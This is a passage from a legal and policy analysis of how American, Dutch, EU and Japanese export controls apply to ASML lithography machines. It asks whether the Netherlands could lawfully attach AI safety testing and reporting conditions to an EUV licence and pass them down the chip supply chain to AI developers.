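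The Dutch used the listing route in September 2024. ASML (2024) announced on 6 September that the Dutch government had published a wider licence requirement, effective the next day. As a result, and "in line with" section 734.4(a)(3), ASML would apply to the Dutch government rather than the American one for licences to ship the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its financial outlook. That may be right for the company, which still needed a licence, but the change meant that Dutch officials again decided on these sales.

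Three months later, the new American rules caused ASML no immediate trouble because of the list of 33. Van Gerven (2024), in *ASM, ASML and Nexperia not impacted by new US semicon export crackdown*, added that this could change if the Dutch adopted the same controls.

The Dutch government gained the power to decide, but perhaps less freedom than the exemption's wording suggests. On paper, it could license the sale of an NXT:1980i to an advanced Chinese factory. But the bureau wrote the exemption and can rewrite it without Dutch agreement, and Congress could do the same through the MATCH Act. *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML's China sales unacceptable. The Dutch therefore have reason to keep their decisions about China close to American preferences.

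A safety condition would not endanger the exemption in the same way. The equivalence test covers shipments to China and other embargoed destinations, whereas the test condition concerns a machine bound for Taiwan. The Netherlands is also exempt by name, so it does not have to pass the equivalence test. Neither route to exemption limits the additional requirements an ally may place on its exporters.

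### A DUV machine for a Chinese factory

ASML wants to send an NXT:1980i from Veldhoven to a factory in China that makes advanced logic chips. The answer has changed several times:

- Until 16 November 2023, the Dutch did not require a licence for this model, and under the ordinary 25 per cent threshold it was probably outside American rules too.
- From 17 November 2023, the zero threshold applied and the Netherlands had not listed the machine, so ASML needed an American licence and no Dutch one.
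- From 7 September 2024, the Netherlands had listed it, so ASML needed a Dutch licence and no American one.
- Since December 2024, the Footnote 5 rule has covered the machine if the buyer is a Footnote 5 company, and since January 2025 it has covered any Chinese plant making advanced logic chips. ASML is still exempt from the American licence when it ships from the Netherlands.

A more capable model, such as the NXT:2050i, falls under the equipment rule instead. It is subject to American rules because it is a listed product, contains chips, and is going to China, a covered destination. The country exemption removes the licence requirement, so the Dutch government again decides whether ASML can ship it. But the machine is still subject to American rules, so if the bureau took the Netherlands off its list of exempt countries, ASML would need an American licence for the same shipment.

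### An EUV machine for Taiwan

The test condition concerns a sale to TSMC, and American rules have much less reach over that sale. ASML needs a Dutch licence for the machine. The equipment rule covers EUV machines, and the chips inside would satisfy the technology link, but Taiwan is not a covered destination. The Footnote 5 rule does not apply because TSMC is not one of the listed companies and its Taiwanese plants are not in an embargoed country. Section 734.4(a)(3) covers only mid-range DUV machines.

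The ordinary de minimis rule is harder to rule out. It applies if the American components that would need a licence for Taiwan make up more than 25 per cent of an EUV machine's value. ASML says it needs American licences for its EUV systems, but these could cover the finished machines or only the American parts and technology that go into them. Either way, Washington already has some legal control over the supply of EUV machines, though not through the rules it wrote in December 2024.

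Washington could also extend those rules. The bureau says American law lets it make such changes in a final rule without first seeking public comment. The December 2024 rule took effect on December 2, three days before its formal publication, and companies had until the end of the month to comply with its main provisions. Adding Taiwan to the equipment rule's destinations would take a short amendment. But it would only give Washington another way to stop TSMC from getting machines, and it would hurt American chip designers as much as withholding Cymer's light sources would.

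American law applies again one step later in the supply chain, because another foreign direct product rule covers advanced AI chips made with American technology, whatever their destination. The chips that TSMC makes on the Dutch machine are therefore subject to American rules, although other provisions determine whether a given shipment needs a licence.

### Either refusal stops the sale

Under the regulations, complying with American requirements does not relieve anyone of duties under foreign law, and vice versa, so a company that has permission from one government still has to obey the other. When two governments have authority over a machine, there are four possible outcomes. "Allows" here includes cases in which a government does not require a licence.

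| | United States allows | United States refuses |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands allows** | Sale goes ahead: EUV machine to TSMC | No sale: NXT:1980i to an advanced Chinese plant, late 2023 |
| **Netherlands refuses** | No sale: NXT:2050i to some Chinese customers, late 2023 | No sale: EUV machine to China |

The two mixed cases happened at almost the same time. ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024), dated 1 January, announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, which affected a small number of customers in China. It also described new American restrictions on mid-range DUV machines for a limited number of advanced plants. The American entry is based on the assumption that Washington would have refused the licence applications, which is likely given the rule's purpose. The Dutch entry shows that a Dutch decision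 was legally enough to stop the shipment, although Washington wanted the same outcome.

The stricter rule therefore prevails, which favours the Dutch in a dispute over the test condition. If the Netherlands allows a sale to TSMC only with testing commitments, and the United States would allow it without any, American permission does not make the unconditional sale legal.

Two governments can make demands that a company cannot satisfy together. If the Dutch require a buyer to hand over certain records and the Americans forbid it, neither rule is simply stricter, and the buyer cannot lawfully go ahead. The test condition fails if nobody can lawfully meet it.

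### Could Washington compel a sale or forbid a condition?

Nothing in the de minimis or foreign direct product rules compels a company to sell. The general prohibition that enforces the foreign direct product rules begins "You may not, without a license or license exception", then lists exporting from abroad, re-exporting and transferring covered goods. A licence lifts that prohibition but creates no duty to ship. If the bureau gave ASML an American licence for every EUV machine it could build, ASML would still break Dutch law by shipping one without the Dutch licence.

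The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the United States order companies to accept contracts. It could matter for Cymer or Nvidia, but it gives Washington no practical means of ordering a Dutch company to move a machine out of Veldhoven against the orders of the Dutch government. To enforce a refusal, Dutch officials can hold 40 containers at a port or an airport, while the United States has to rely on penalties against the company and on withholding parts. These measures cannot move a machine, but they are powerful against ASML because it does so much business in the United States.

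American law could forbid compliance with a condition more easily than it could force a sale. The current rules apply to exporters, re-exporters and their customers, and do not ban accepting a foreign government's safety terms. Some of them could still hinder outside testing. Letting a foreign national inspect controlled technology or source code counts as an export, even inside the United States. If a Dutch condition sent foreign testers into an American laboratory to examine such material, the inspection could therefore require an American licence. Many of these disclosures to testers from friendly countries need no licence today, and tests that only put questions to a finished model would reveal no source code. The Dutch could reduce the risk further by accepting tests carried out by Americans. But an American government that wanted to obstruct the condition could tighten the licence requirements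 for the information that testers need.

A direct ban would be more effective, and American law already has a model for one. The antiboycott provisions of the export regulations bar American companies, and foreign subsidiaries they control, from joining unsanctioned foreign boycotts of countries friendly to the United States. A company may not, for example, agree to avoid business with Israel to win a contract with another state. These provisions do not cover the test condition, because it is not a boycott of a country. Washington would need a new rule, and probably new legislation or emergency powers, to bar American companies from accepting foreign AI safety terms.

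Such a ban would apply most directly to Nvidia, the cloud companies and OpenAI, which are all American. TSMC could still sign the Dutch terms, but its largest customers could not lawfully make the promises TSMC needed from them. The Netherlands could then drop its condition or keep it, in which case the machine would stay in Veldhoven or go unused for those customers. Either way, Washington would have defeated the policy, though it still could not force ASML to ship.

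The no-override premise therefore holds for the American rules as they stood in August 2026, except that testers might need licences, and leaving aside pressure outside the law such as tariffs. It is less certain to hold if Washington writes new rules. A ban on complying with the Dutch terms would hurt the United States, because American companies would lose access to chips made on any machine sold under those terms. The lighter the terms, the harder it would be to persuade Nvidia that fighting them was worth that loss.

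### The limits of enforcement

American officials cannot enforce these rules abroad the way they can at home. The bureau may investigate in other countries, check buyers before granting licences and inspect goods after delivery, but its regulations require officials to act with due care and, as far as possible, within the host country's laws. In practice they need cooperation from the host government or the company. Exporters do much of the work, because they must investigate warning signs and refuse suspicious orders.

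The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in January 2025 that its controls had "not entirely prevented" advanced chips from reaching China. Some buyers used shell companies and foreign subsidiaries, and chip designers could misstate a chip's capabilities. A foundry's contracts might not let it examine the design file, and it could lose track of a chip once another company packaged it. The bureau responded by presuming that advanced logic chips were restricted unless a trusted designer or packaging company was involved or the transistor count was low enough.

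Lithography machines are far easier to track than chips because they are enormous, few factories can use them, and their maker sends engineers to keep them running. The Dutch could probably tell whether TSMC had moved one. But the test condition also requires them to know who uses the chips, and there they would face the same problems as the bureau, with a smaller staff and less authority over the companies involved. The American experience suggests that this part of the scheme would be hard to enforce, but the comparison is imperfect. Smugglers set out to evade the American controls, while the main companies under a safety condition would be large, known and mostly unwilling to lie to a regulator.

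### Designing out American parts

Companies can try to escape American control by removing its legal basis. Under a 25 per cent threshold, a manufacturer may need to replace only enough American parts to get below it. Under a zero threshold, it must remove every controlled American part and gains no legal benefit until the last one is gone. Even a manufacturer that bought all its components in Europe and Japan could fall under the foreign direct product rule if a foundry used an American etching tool to make one of the chips.

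To escape the rule, a toolmaker would need chips from factories that use no American-derived equipment, which ASML cannot manage for now. China has a much stronger incentive than ASML to stop relying on American technology, because its factories face the restrictions directly and cannot count on an exemption. If it built a chip industry without that technology, it would escape American authority and, in time, the Dutch chokepoint.

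Exemptions from American licensing give Dutch and Japanese toolmakers little reason to pay for a redesign, though a firm that expects to lose its exemption has good reason to start early. Similarly, if the Dutch attached safety conditions that TSMC found intolerable, TSMC and its customers would have more reason to fund alternatives, such as the American start-ups working on lithography. A light condition would give them little reason to pay for a rival machine.

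## What Dutch, European and Japanese law lets a government require

American rules let the Netherlands add its own requirements to an export licence. European Union law and the Dutch rules that implement it determine whether Dutch ministers have the power to add the test condition. They probably can add it for a machine going to Taiwan, if they tie the condition closely enough to security, but they cannot add it for an EUV machine going to the United States.

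### The European regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021) applies directly in every member state. It contains a common list of dual-use goods, and exporters need authorisation to send anything on it out of the EU. The list includes EUV machines because its entry for lithography equipment covers every wafer-printing machine that uses light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres.

The European Commission updates the list, but only to match commitments that the member states have accepted internationally. Many of these come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about forty states that agree on which arms and dual-use goods to control. Every member, including Russia, has to consent to an addition. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, estimates that an addition can take up to three years. In 2025 the EU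 states got round the consent requirement by all accepting the same further commitments. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* then added high-end AI chips and more chipmaking tools to the list. Some of the additions dealt with risks on which the international bodies had not reached unanimity, according to the University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025*.

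National authorities decide on individual licences. ASML has to apply in the Netherlands, where it is established. If it tried to export a machine through a subsidiary in another member state, the Dutch could require a licence for the transfer within the EU. Another member state that fears for its essential security interests can ask the Dutch to refuse or change a licence, but the Dutch only have to consult it, not agree. An objection binds them only when the goods are in the objecting state. For example, if ASML shipped a German laser straight from Germany to Taiwan on a Dutch licence, German officials would have ten working days to object.

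Article 15 requires a member state to weigh "all relevant considerations" when it decides on a licence. These include international commitments, sanctions, national foreign and security policy, the intended end-use and the risk of diversion to someone else. The article introduces these examples with the word "including", so the list is not exhaustive.

Under Article 9, a member state may ban the export of a good that is not on the common list, or require a licence for it, on two grounds: human rights and public security (including the prevention of terrorism). It must tell the Commission and the other member states precisely why. A government therefore needs a narrower justification to control a new good than to decide about one already on the list.

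### The Dutch order on chipmaking equipment

The Netherlands used Article 9 in June 2023. The *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023), an order in the Dutch official gazette, prohibits exporting certain chipmaking equipment without a licence from the trade minister. It took effect on 1 September 2023 and is based on the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree, which in turn relies on Article 9. Applicants must name the recipient, end-user and final destination, and customs can ask for the sales contract and a statement of end-use.

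The explanatory note gives mainly military reasons. The government wants to check in advance who will use the equipment and for what, because advanced chips can make a crucial contribution to high-grade weapons systems and weapons of mass destruction. The minister added that uncontrolled exports could have other significant long-term consequences for the public security of the Netherlands and its allies, but did not describe them. The note also calls the requirement proportionate partly because of the country's exceptional position in the chip supply chain, so the government has already used its chokepoint as a legal argument.

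The order names no country. Its licence requirement applies to exports from the customs territory of the EU, so shipments to the United States and China need a licence, but a shipment to Germany does not. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the measure was neutral between countries and not aimed specifically at China. The order's wording suits a safety condition because a minister who wants to set terms for a friendly buyer needs a licence requirement that covers friendly destinations.

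Dutch ministers have amended the order three times:

- The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024) extended it to older immersion DUV machines from 7 September 2024. These are machines with an overlay between 1.50 and 2.40 nanometres, overlay being the accuracy with which a machine lines up one layer of a chip with the layer beneath.
- The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025) added inspection and deposition tools, some software, and equipment that raises a controlled DUV machine's output by 1 per cent or more, from 1 April 2025.
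- The Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (2025) removed the best DUV machines from the Dutch list, because they had moved to the common EU list on 15 November.

The older DUV machines and many of the inspection tools stayed on the Dutch list. The government expected the 2023 order to bring 24 applications at the start and 20 a year afterwards, and the 2024 extension to add nine at first and then five a year. These numbers are small enough that officials could write separate terms for each application.

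### The power to attach conditions

Article 4 of the Dutch order lets the minister attach conditions and restrictions to a licence, and Article 5 lets the minister revoke the licence if the holder ignores them. But the order does not apply to EUV machines, because they are on the common list. The licence for TSMC's machine comes under the EU regulation, where the power to set conditions is only implied.

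The regulation's definition of a company's compliance programme mentions the "terms and conditions" of licences. One of its recitals (introductory statements of purpose) calls for harmonising licensing conditions where appropriate. Article 16 allows an authority to modify a licence it has granted, and the standard licence form has a space for information required by national law. These provisions all imply that national authorities set conditions. A government that may refuse a licence can generally also grant it with conditions, and a Dutch court would probably accept that much.

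A licence binds the company that holds it, which here is ASML. TSMC enters the procedure through the end-use statement that normally accompanies an individual licence, and it could make its promises there. Revoking the licence achieves little once the machine has been delivered, so spare parts give the Dutch more leverage over TSMC at that stage. The trade minister, Reinette Klever, confirmed in answers to parliament that the order also covers specially designed parts, software and technology for controlled machines (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dassen (Volt)*, 2024). The EU list also covers specially designed components of lithography equipment. It exempts the minimum technology needed to run and repair a machine whose export the authorities have approved, so the Dutch could withhold a replacement part but not the instructions for fitting it.

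The content of a condition is harder to defend than the power to set one. Under Dutch administrative law, an authority may use a power only for the purpose for which it was granted, and must not impose burdens out of proportion to that purpose. According to the explanatory note to the 2023 order, conditions are expected mainly where extra safeguards are needed to ensure that the goods arrive and serve the declared use. This does not rule out other conditions, but TSMC would be using the machine as declared, and a safety condition would concern what other companies do with the chips.

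### Whether AI safety is a lawful ground

The regulation does not define public security. In two 1995 cases about German export controls, *Werner* and *Leifer*, the EU's Court of Justice held that the term covers external security as well as order at home, and that a serious disturbance to foreign relations can affect it. The court left national authorities some discretion but required their measures to be proportionate. For an EUV machine, the Dutch would not strictly need to meet the public security test, since Article 15 allows them to weigh national security policy and any other relevant consideration. They would be wise to meet it anyway, because a court would look to the same concerns when deciding what the licensing power is for.

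Some parts of AI safety fit these concerns well. Preventing the spread of biological and chemical weapons is one of the regulation's central aims, and outside tests of whether a model can help someone build such weapons directly serve it. There is also a good case for tests of offensive hacking ability. Reporting large training runs is easier to defend as a way of knowing which models to test than as an end in itself. The risk that a company might lose control of a very capable system is harder to fit, because the danger would come from an accident rather than a hostile user, and experts disagree about how likely it is. The wording still allows it, because a threat to "public security" doesn't have to come from an enemy, and the 2023 note already relies on unspecified long-term consequences. Requirements about bias or consumer protection would almost certainly not qualify.

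The Dutch government already reasons from chipmaking machines to chips to weapons, and the EU regulation treats the use of production equipment to make military goods as a military end-use. The test condition adds one more step to that chain: a lithography machine prints chips, someone else trains a model on them, and a third person might misuse the model. ASML's lawyers would object that the machine is too far removed from the harm. EU law also has a precedent for licensing based on harm other than weapons, since exporters may need a licence for surveillance technology if the authorities warn them that the buyer may use it for repression.

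In these cases, however, the licensing office suspects a particular buyer, whereas nobody suspects TSMC, and the companies that the test condition is meant to influence are well-known American firms with lawful businesses. Proportionality is therefore the ministry's weakest point. ASML could also argue that the EU has a more direct instrument in its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models on the European market to evaluate them. The ministry could reply that the Act may never apply to a model that a company trains and uses only in-house in the United States.

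A condition limited to reporting and to tests for weapons and cyber dangers would therefore probably survive in court, partly because judges tend to defer to ministers on security. The moratorium PauseAI demands would be much less likely to survive, since the burden would be enormous and the evidence is in dispute. ASML is the company best placed to bring a case, but it has good reasons to avoid a fight with the government that decides on its licences.

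### A machine for Intel and a machine for TSMC

EU law treats an EUV machine for Intel's factories in Oregon differently from one for TSMC in Taiwan. Union general export authorisation EU001, a standing permission that any exporter may use if it meets the published terms, covers exports to the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Iceland, Switzerland and Liechtenstein, but not to Taiwan or South Korea. It applies to everything on the common list except a short list of sensitive goods, such as stealth materials and dangerous pathogens, so it includes lithography equipment.

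| Equipment | Controlled by | To Taiwan | To the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | EU common list | Dutch licence | EU001 |
| Best immersion DUV machines (overlay up to 1.50 nm) | EU common list | Dutch licence | EU001 |
| Older immersion DUV machines (overlay 1.50 to 2.40 nm) | Dutch order | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| Some inspection and deposition tools | Dutch order | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |

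ASML can send an EUV machine to Intel without applying to the Dutch government. It declares that it is using EU001 and notifies the authorities the first time. Member states can ask exporters to register and report what they ship, but EU001 gives them no power to set rules for the buyer. The Dutch cannot bring back a national licence requirement, because Article 9 covers only goods that are not on the common list. The authorities can block the use of EU001 if they warn the exporter that the goods may serve weapons of mass destruction or the armed forces of an embargoed country, or if they doubt that the exporter will follow the rules. An ordinary sale to Intel fits none of these cases.

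TSMC could also avoid the test condition, because EU001 depends on the destination, not the buyer. A machine for TSMC's plant in Arizona or Japan needs no Dutch licence, and one for its plant in Germany never leaves the EU. The condition would therefore bind TSMC only in Taiwan. For now it would still cover most of the fabrication that matters, because Taiwan dominates the leading edge and the Dutch could set the same terms for Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea. But a burdensome condition would give TSMC a reason to install its next machines in Arizona.

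The Dutch gave up some of this power on 15 November 2025, when the best DUV machines moved from the Dutch order to the common list. Until then, a sale to Intel needed a Dutch licence. The customs form from the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax and customs service, offers only individual and global licences for goods under the order, with no general permission for allies. The move gave the Dutch a control that applies across the EU, but they lost their say over sales to the United States and Japan. They may not have minded, since the Staatscourant's *Nationale Algemene Uitvoervergunning NL900* (2024) had already spared exporters to the EU001 countries from applying for individual licences for goods on another national list, which covers quantum and chip technology among other things.

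Only the Commission could close the gap. Article 17 allows it to remove a destination or a type of good from EU001 after consulting national experts and considering international commitments and geopolitical developments. Removing lithography equipment would be far less drastic than removing the United States, but the European Parliament and the member states could still object. A Dutch minister might instead try to grant the Taiwan licence only if ASML put the same safety terms into its contract with Intel. A court would probably see that as using one licence to control an export that EU law already authorises. The lawful Dutch leverage over Intel comes from older DUV machines and inspection tools, but American companies sell alternatives to these or have long been able to stockpile them.

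### EU trade policy and world trade rules

Trade policy belongs exclusively to the EU. The regulation was adopted under the treaty article on the common commercial policy, and one of its recitals places national export decisions within that policy. Klever told parliament in 2024 that export control is a national competence in which the Commission only helps to coordinate. This is right about licensing, which the regulation makes the responsibility of national authorities. But the Dutch hold that power within an EU framework, and the Commission could take them to the Court of Justice if it believed they were using licences to run their own AI policy towards other countries.

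The Dutch would answer that the condition protects security. They might also cite the EU's general export rules, which allow national restrictions to protect human life and health. The dual-use regulation preserves that right in its provisions on goods outside the common list, so the right is a doubtful basis for a condition on an EUV machine. The Commission would have to decide the case was worth a dispute with a member state, and the proceedings would take years.

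World trade law is stricter on paper. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the World Trade Organization's treaty on goods, prohibits export restrictions other than duties and taxes, including restrictions imposed through export licences. It also requires governments to treat exports to all members alike. Taiwan is a member, so a condition that applies to a machine for Taiwan but not to the same machine for the United States breaks both rules.

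The usual reply is the security exception in Article XXI, which lets a government take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. It covers only trade in nuclear materials, trade in arms or in goods that supply a military, and war or another emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel ruled, in a case about Russia's restrictions on goods in transit from Ukraine, that governments have wide freedom to judge what is necessary but that panels may check whether one of these situations exists. In 2022 other panels rejected the United States' claim that the exception covered its steel tariffs. The Netherlands has no emergency in its relations with Taiwan, so it would have to argue that AI chips indirectly supply armed forces. That is true of some chips but has little to do with making Anthropic report a training run.

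The treaty's exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health fits a safety condition better. But it forbids arbitrary discrimination between countries in similar circumstances, and EU001 discriminates in this way between Taiwan and the United States. Emphasising safety would therefore make it harder for the Dutch to explain why Intel is exempt.

These rules are unlikely to stop the condition in practice. The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, so in most disputes the losing side can block a ruling by appealing. Taiwan may be reluctant to bring a case against the only supplier of the machines its main industry needs. The United States would be an awkward complainant because its own chip controls depend on a broad reading of the security exception. The Commission speaks for the EU at the WTO, so it would have to defend a policy it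 might not like.

### Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act

Japan controls exports through a 1949 act. According to regulations published by Japanese Law Translation, exporters of specified goods to specified destinations apply to the Minister of Economy, Trade and Industry for permission under Article 48. The cabinet specifies the goods and destinations by order, which appears in English as Respectus' *Export Trade Control Order* (2024). The government could therefore add 23 types of chipmaking equipment to the controls in 2023 without a new law.

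Unlike the EU regulation, the Japanese act explicitly allows the minister to attach conditions to a permission, under Article 67. The minister can change them later, but they must be the minimum necessary to ensure that the exporter properly carries out what was permitted. A promise about where a tool will be installed fits within that limit. Japan would find it harder than the Netherlands to argue that a promise about how AI developers will test their models is the minimum necessary, because it is much further removed from the sale of an etching machine or a wafer coating.

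The ground for control is also narrower than "all relevant considerations". Article 48 now refers to international peace and security. In 1969 the Tokyo District Court ruled that officials had unlawfully refused permission to send goods to a trade exhibition in China, because they had acted on the Western allies' embargo list and the act then allowed restrictions only for economic reasons. The court awarded no damages, but the case suggests that a Japanese minister who wanted to act on AI accidents would be safer changing the law first.

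Japan has more freedom than the Netherlands to decide which countries get lighter treatment. Its government has long kept a list of trusted trade partners, once known as "white countries", whose buyers can receive goods under simpler bulk licences. It removed South Korea from the list in 2019, and it could likewise require individual licences for sales to the United States without anyone else's approval, which the Dutch can't do for EUV machines. For the tools it began controlling in 2023, Japan gave simpler treatment to about forty countries and regions, including the United States and Taiwan, so it would first have to withdraw that treatment or write the condition into the bulk licences.

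The Japanese minister can also demand information from more people. According to UNEP's summary of the export order, *Cabinet Order No. 378 of 1949*, this power covers exporters, producers and "any other person concerned", but only as far as necessary to enforce the rules. This power would help the minister check whether a Japanese supplier had kept to its licence, but it would be of little use against an American AI company that the minister cannot compel to answer.

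### What allied governments lack

CSIS finds that America's allies can all put chips and chipmaking tools on a control list, but have weaker versions of the other American export control instruments or none. For the test condition, the most serious gap is the lack of an equivalent to the foreign direct product rule. A chip made in Taiwan on a Dutch machine is not a Dutch export, so Dutch law does not cover it. The EU has had high-end AI chips on its control list since 2025, but exporters need a licence only for chips that leave the EU, and most of TSMC's chips never enter it.

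Dutch export controls also stop applying when production moves abroad. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese chemical makers responded to the 2019 controls by producing in their South Korean subsidiaries. ASML could not easily move EUV assembly abroad, but the tools it makes in San Jose are already outside Dutch licensing.

The allies also have nothing as broad as the American Entity List. According to CSIS, EU countries have no company lists in their export control law and must use sanctions to target a particular firm, while Japan's list covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. The Dutch don't need a list to deal with TSMC, because they can assess it in each licence application. But a list would help if a single AI developer broke its promises. The US could put that developer on the Entity List and cut off its supplies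 from many companies at once. The Dutch could only refuse ASML's next licence, which would punish TSMC and all its customers, or press TSMC to drop the developer.

Controls on services are limited too. Allied governments restrict their citizens' work abroad only when it supports weapons of mass destruction, and unlike the United States, they do not count advanced chipmaking as such support. The EU regulation also exempts the minimum technical help needed to maintain a machine approved for export. If TSMC broke the test condition, the Dutch could withhold spare parts, but EU export law would give them little basis for ordering ASML's engineers out of TSMC's factories.

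CSIS attributes the gap between American and allied controls only partly to missing legal powers, since the Netherlands and Japan found enough authority in existing law once they decided to act in 2023. Existing law is less adequate for a safety condition. The Dutch could impose one on ASML under the present rules, but they would need a new EU regulation to regulate the chips abroad, as the Americans do. Without it, every company after ASML in the supply chain would be bound only by what it had agreed to in a contract.

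## Carrying a safety condition from the machine to the AI developer

A Dutch licence directly binds only ASML, which is several sales removed from OpenAI and Anthropic. The reach premise holds only if each company passes the test condition on to its customer, and someone notices and responds when a company breaks it.

Flow-down works well in government procurement. American defence contractors must write cybersecurity requirements into many of their subcontracts, and subcontractors accept them because the money comes from the government that sets the terms. Under the test condition, the government sets the terms but pays nobody. OpenAI pays a cloud company, whose money reaches Nvidia, then TSMC, then ASML, so each seller has to impose terms on its customer.

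### From ASML to TSMC

ASML would have little choice but to comply, since shipping in breach of its licence is an offence. TSMC would take on its duties by signing the end-use statement, and ASML could repeat them in the sales contract. The Dutch would want TSMC to promise not to move the machine to another country without their consent, which is an ordinary re-export term. They would also want new promises from TSMC to sell AI chips only to buyers who accept the safety terms and to open its sales records to inspection.

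Foreign companies already sign demanding statements for the United States. Its validated end-user programme lets approved companies abroad receive controlled goods without a separate licence for each shipment. In return, they accept limits on use, keep records and allow American officials to inspect their sites, according to the copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. TSMC's factory in Nanjing had this status until Washington withdrew it at the end of 2025. TSMC might accept similar Dutch inspections in Taiwan if the Taiwanese government agreed.

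A harder problem is that the test condition covers only AI chips "made with" the licensed machine. A leading-edge wafer goes through EUV machines many times, and a large factory has many of them. TSMC could print phone chips on the new machine and AI chips on the older ones. It would then meet the condition as written, and no AI developer would have to report anything.

To prevent this, the Dutch condition would have to cover every AI chip from the factory, or every AI chip TSMC makes. The American foreign direct product rule already includes a factory-wide test. Wider wording would make the Dutch condition harder to defend as proportionate, because one new licence would govern the output of machines the Dutch had earlier approved without such terms.

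### From TSMC to the AI developer

TSMC would bind Nvidia through its manufacturing contract. Nvidia cannot get the same volume of chips elsewhere, so it would probably sign if American law allowed it. But TSMC's knowledge of its customers is imperfect. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* reports that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies. In that case TSMC failed to identify the buyer, a much easier task than finding out how a buyer's customers train their models.

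Nvidia would then have to bind the cloud companies, usually through a server maker. A contract binds only those who sign it, so a company that bought used chips from a cloud provider would not be bound unless the resale contract repeated the terms. Patent law would not help, because the US Supreme Court held in *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017) that a company's patent rights in a product end when it sells it. Software gives Nvidia more lasting control, because its chips need its drivers. The company has used a driver licence to forbid customers from putting its consumer graphics chips in data centres, and it could likewise make driver updates depend on the safety terms.

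Cloud companies could bind AI developers most easily, because they already have terms of service and can cut off a customer at once. They may not want to bind them, though, since Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic. Google also designs its own chips, runs its own data centres and trains its own models, so the customer that TSMC must bind is also the developer that must accept testing.

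| Link | What binds the next party | Who can act on a breach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch government to ASML | Licence term | Dutch government | ASML may seek a court ruling |
| ASML to TSMC | End-use statement, sales contract | Dutch government, through later licences | TSMC can print AI chips on other machines |
| TSMC to Nvidia | Manufacturing contract | TSMC | Front companies; TSMC needs Nvidia's orders |
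| Nvidia to cloud company | Sales contract, software licence | Nvidia | Resale; server makers in between |
| Cloud company to AI developer | Terms of service | Cloud company | Cloud companies have stakes in developers |

The Dutch government is not a party to the last three contracts. If OpenAI stopped reporting its training runs, Dutch officials would have to press TSMC, which would have to press Nvidia, which would have to press a cloud company, and each company would lose money by acting. The contracts could give the Dutch state a right to enforce them directly, as many legal systems allow, but the state would probably have to sue in American courts.

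An approved list would shorten the chain. AI developers would sign an undertaking with the Dutch government, which would publish their names. TSMC and Nvidia would supply only cloud companies that agreed to rent large amounts of compute only to developers on the list. Each company would check a name instead of judging how someone else trains AI. The scheme would need few signatures, because a handful of companies own or use most of the world's AI compute, but every signature would be voluntary. Dutch law covers TSMC's promises but nothing further down the chain, where the condition depends on American companies choosing to comply.

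### What a condition could require, and how to check it

**Customer identification** requires a cloud company to determine who rents its chips and who owns the renter. Inspectors can check this by sampling accounts and comparing them with payment and company records. Identification doesn't show whether a model is safe, but without it nobody can tell which developer owes a report.

**Reports of large training runs** are easier to check than they sound, because the runs use so much hardware. California's threshold is 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and if training achieves 40 per cent of that, 100,000 chips perform 4 × 10¹⁹. They would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A cloud company can see that a customer has used 100,000 chips for a month without reading any of its code. But it can't easily tell whether the customer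 is training a model or serving a finished one to users, and a developer could split the work among several providers. An inspector would therefore want to compare developers' reports with cloud companies' usage records.

**Outside testing** leaves no such trace in the hardware, so the evidence is the tester's own report. The main risk is that a developer submits one model for testing and uses another. Testers could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and later compare it with the version in use. To check a model that a company uses only in-house, testers would need access to the company's systems and might also need American licences.

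**Chip location checks** establish whether hardware is where its owner claims. Inspectors can visit, the company can sign a declaration, or the chip can answer a signal from a server in a known place. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the signal's round trip takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 500 kilometres away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never nearer. These checks don't show what the chip is computing. For the test condition, they would help mainly to confirm that chips were still in the data centres of companies that had accepted the terms.

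### What the United States has attached to AI chips

The most ambitious example is the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes it as imposing a worldwide licence requirement on certain advanced chips and the first export controls on model weights. Companies that ran data centres could become validated end-users and avoid individual licences if they met a long set of conditions from the Bureau of Industry and Security:

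- They could not train the most capable closed models outside a list of close allies without permission. The threshold was again 10²⁶ operations.
- They had to report every February and August how many advanced chips they had and in which facility.
- An accredited outside assessor had to certify their security each year.
- American companies with worldwide approval had to keep at least half their AI computing power in the United States. Companies from the listed allies could put no more than 25 per cent outside those countries, and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside them.
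- They were responsible for ensuring that nobody used the chips for censorship, unlawful surveillance or other human rights abuses.

Most of these are security conditions, including the outside assessment, which covered guards, networks and staff vetting. The training limit governed where a company could train a model but required no test of the model, so it only resembles a safety condition. The human rights term comes closest to one, because it restricted what anyone could do with the chips. It shows that a government was willing to limit how chips are used as a condition of supplying them.

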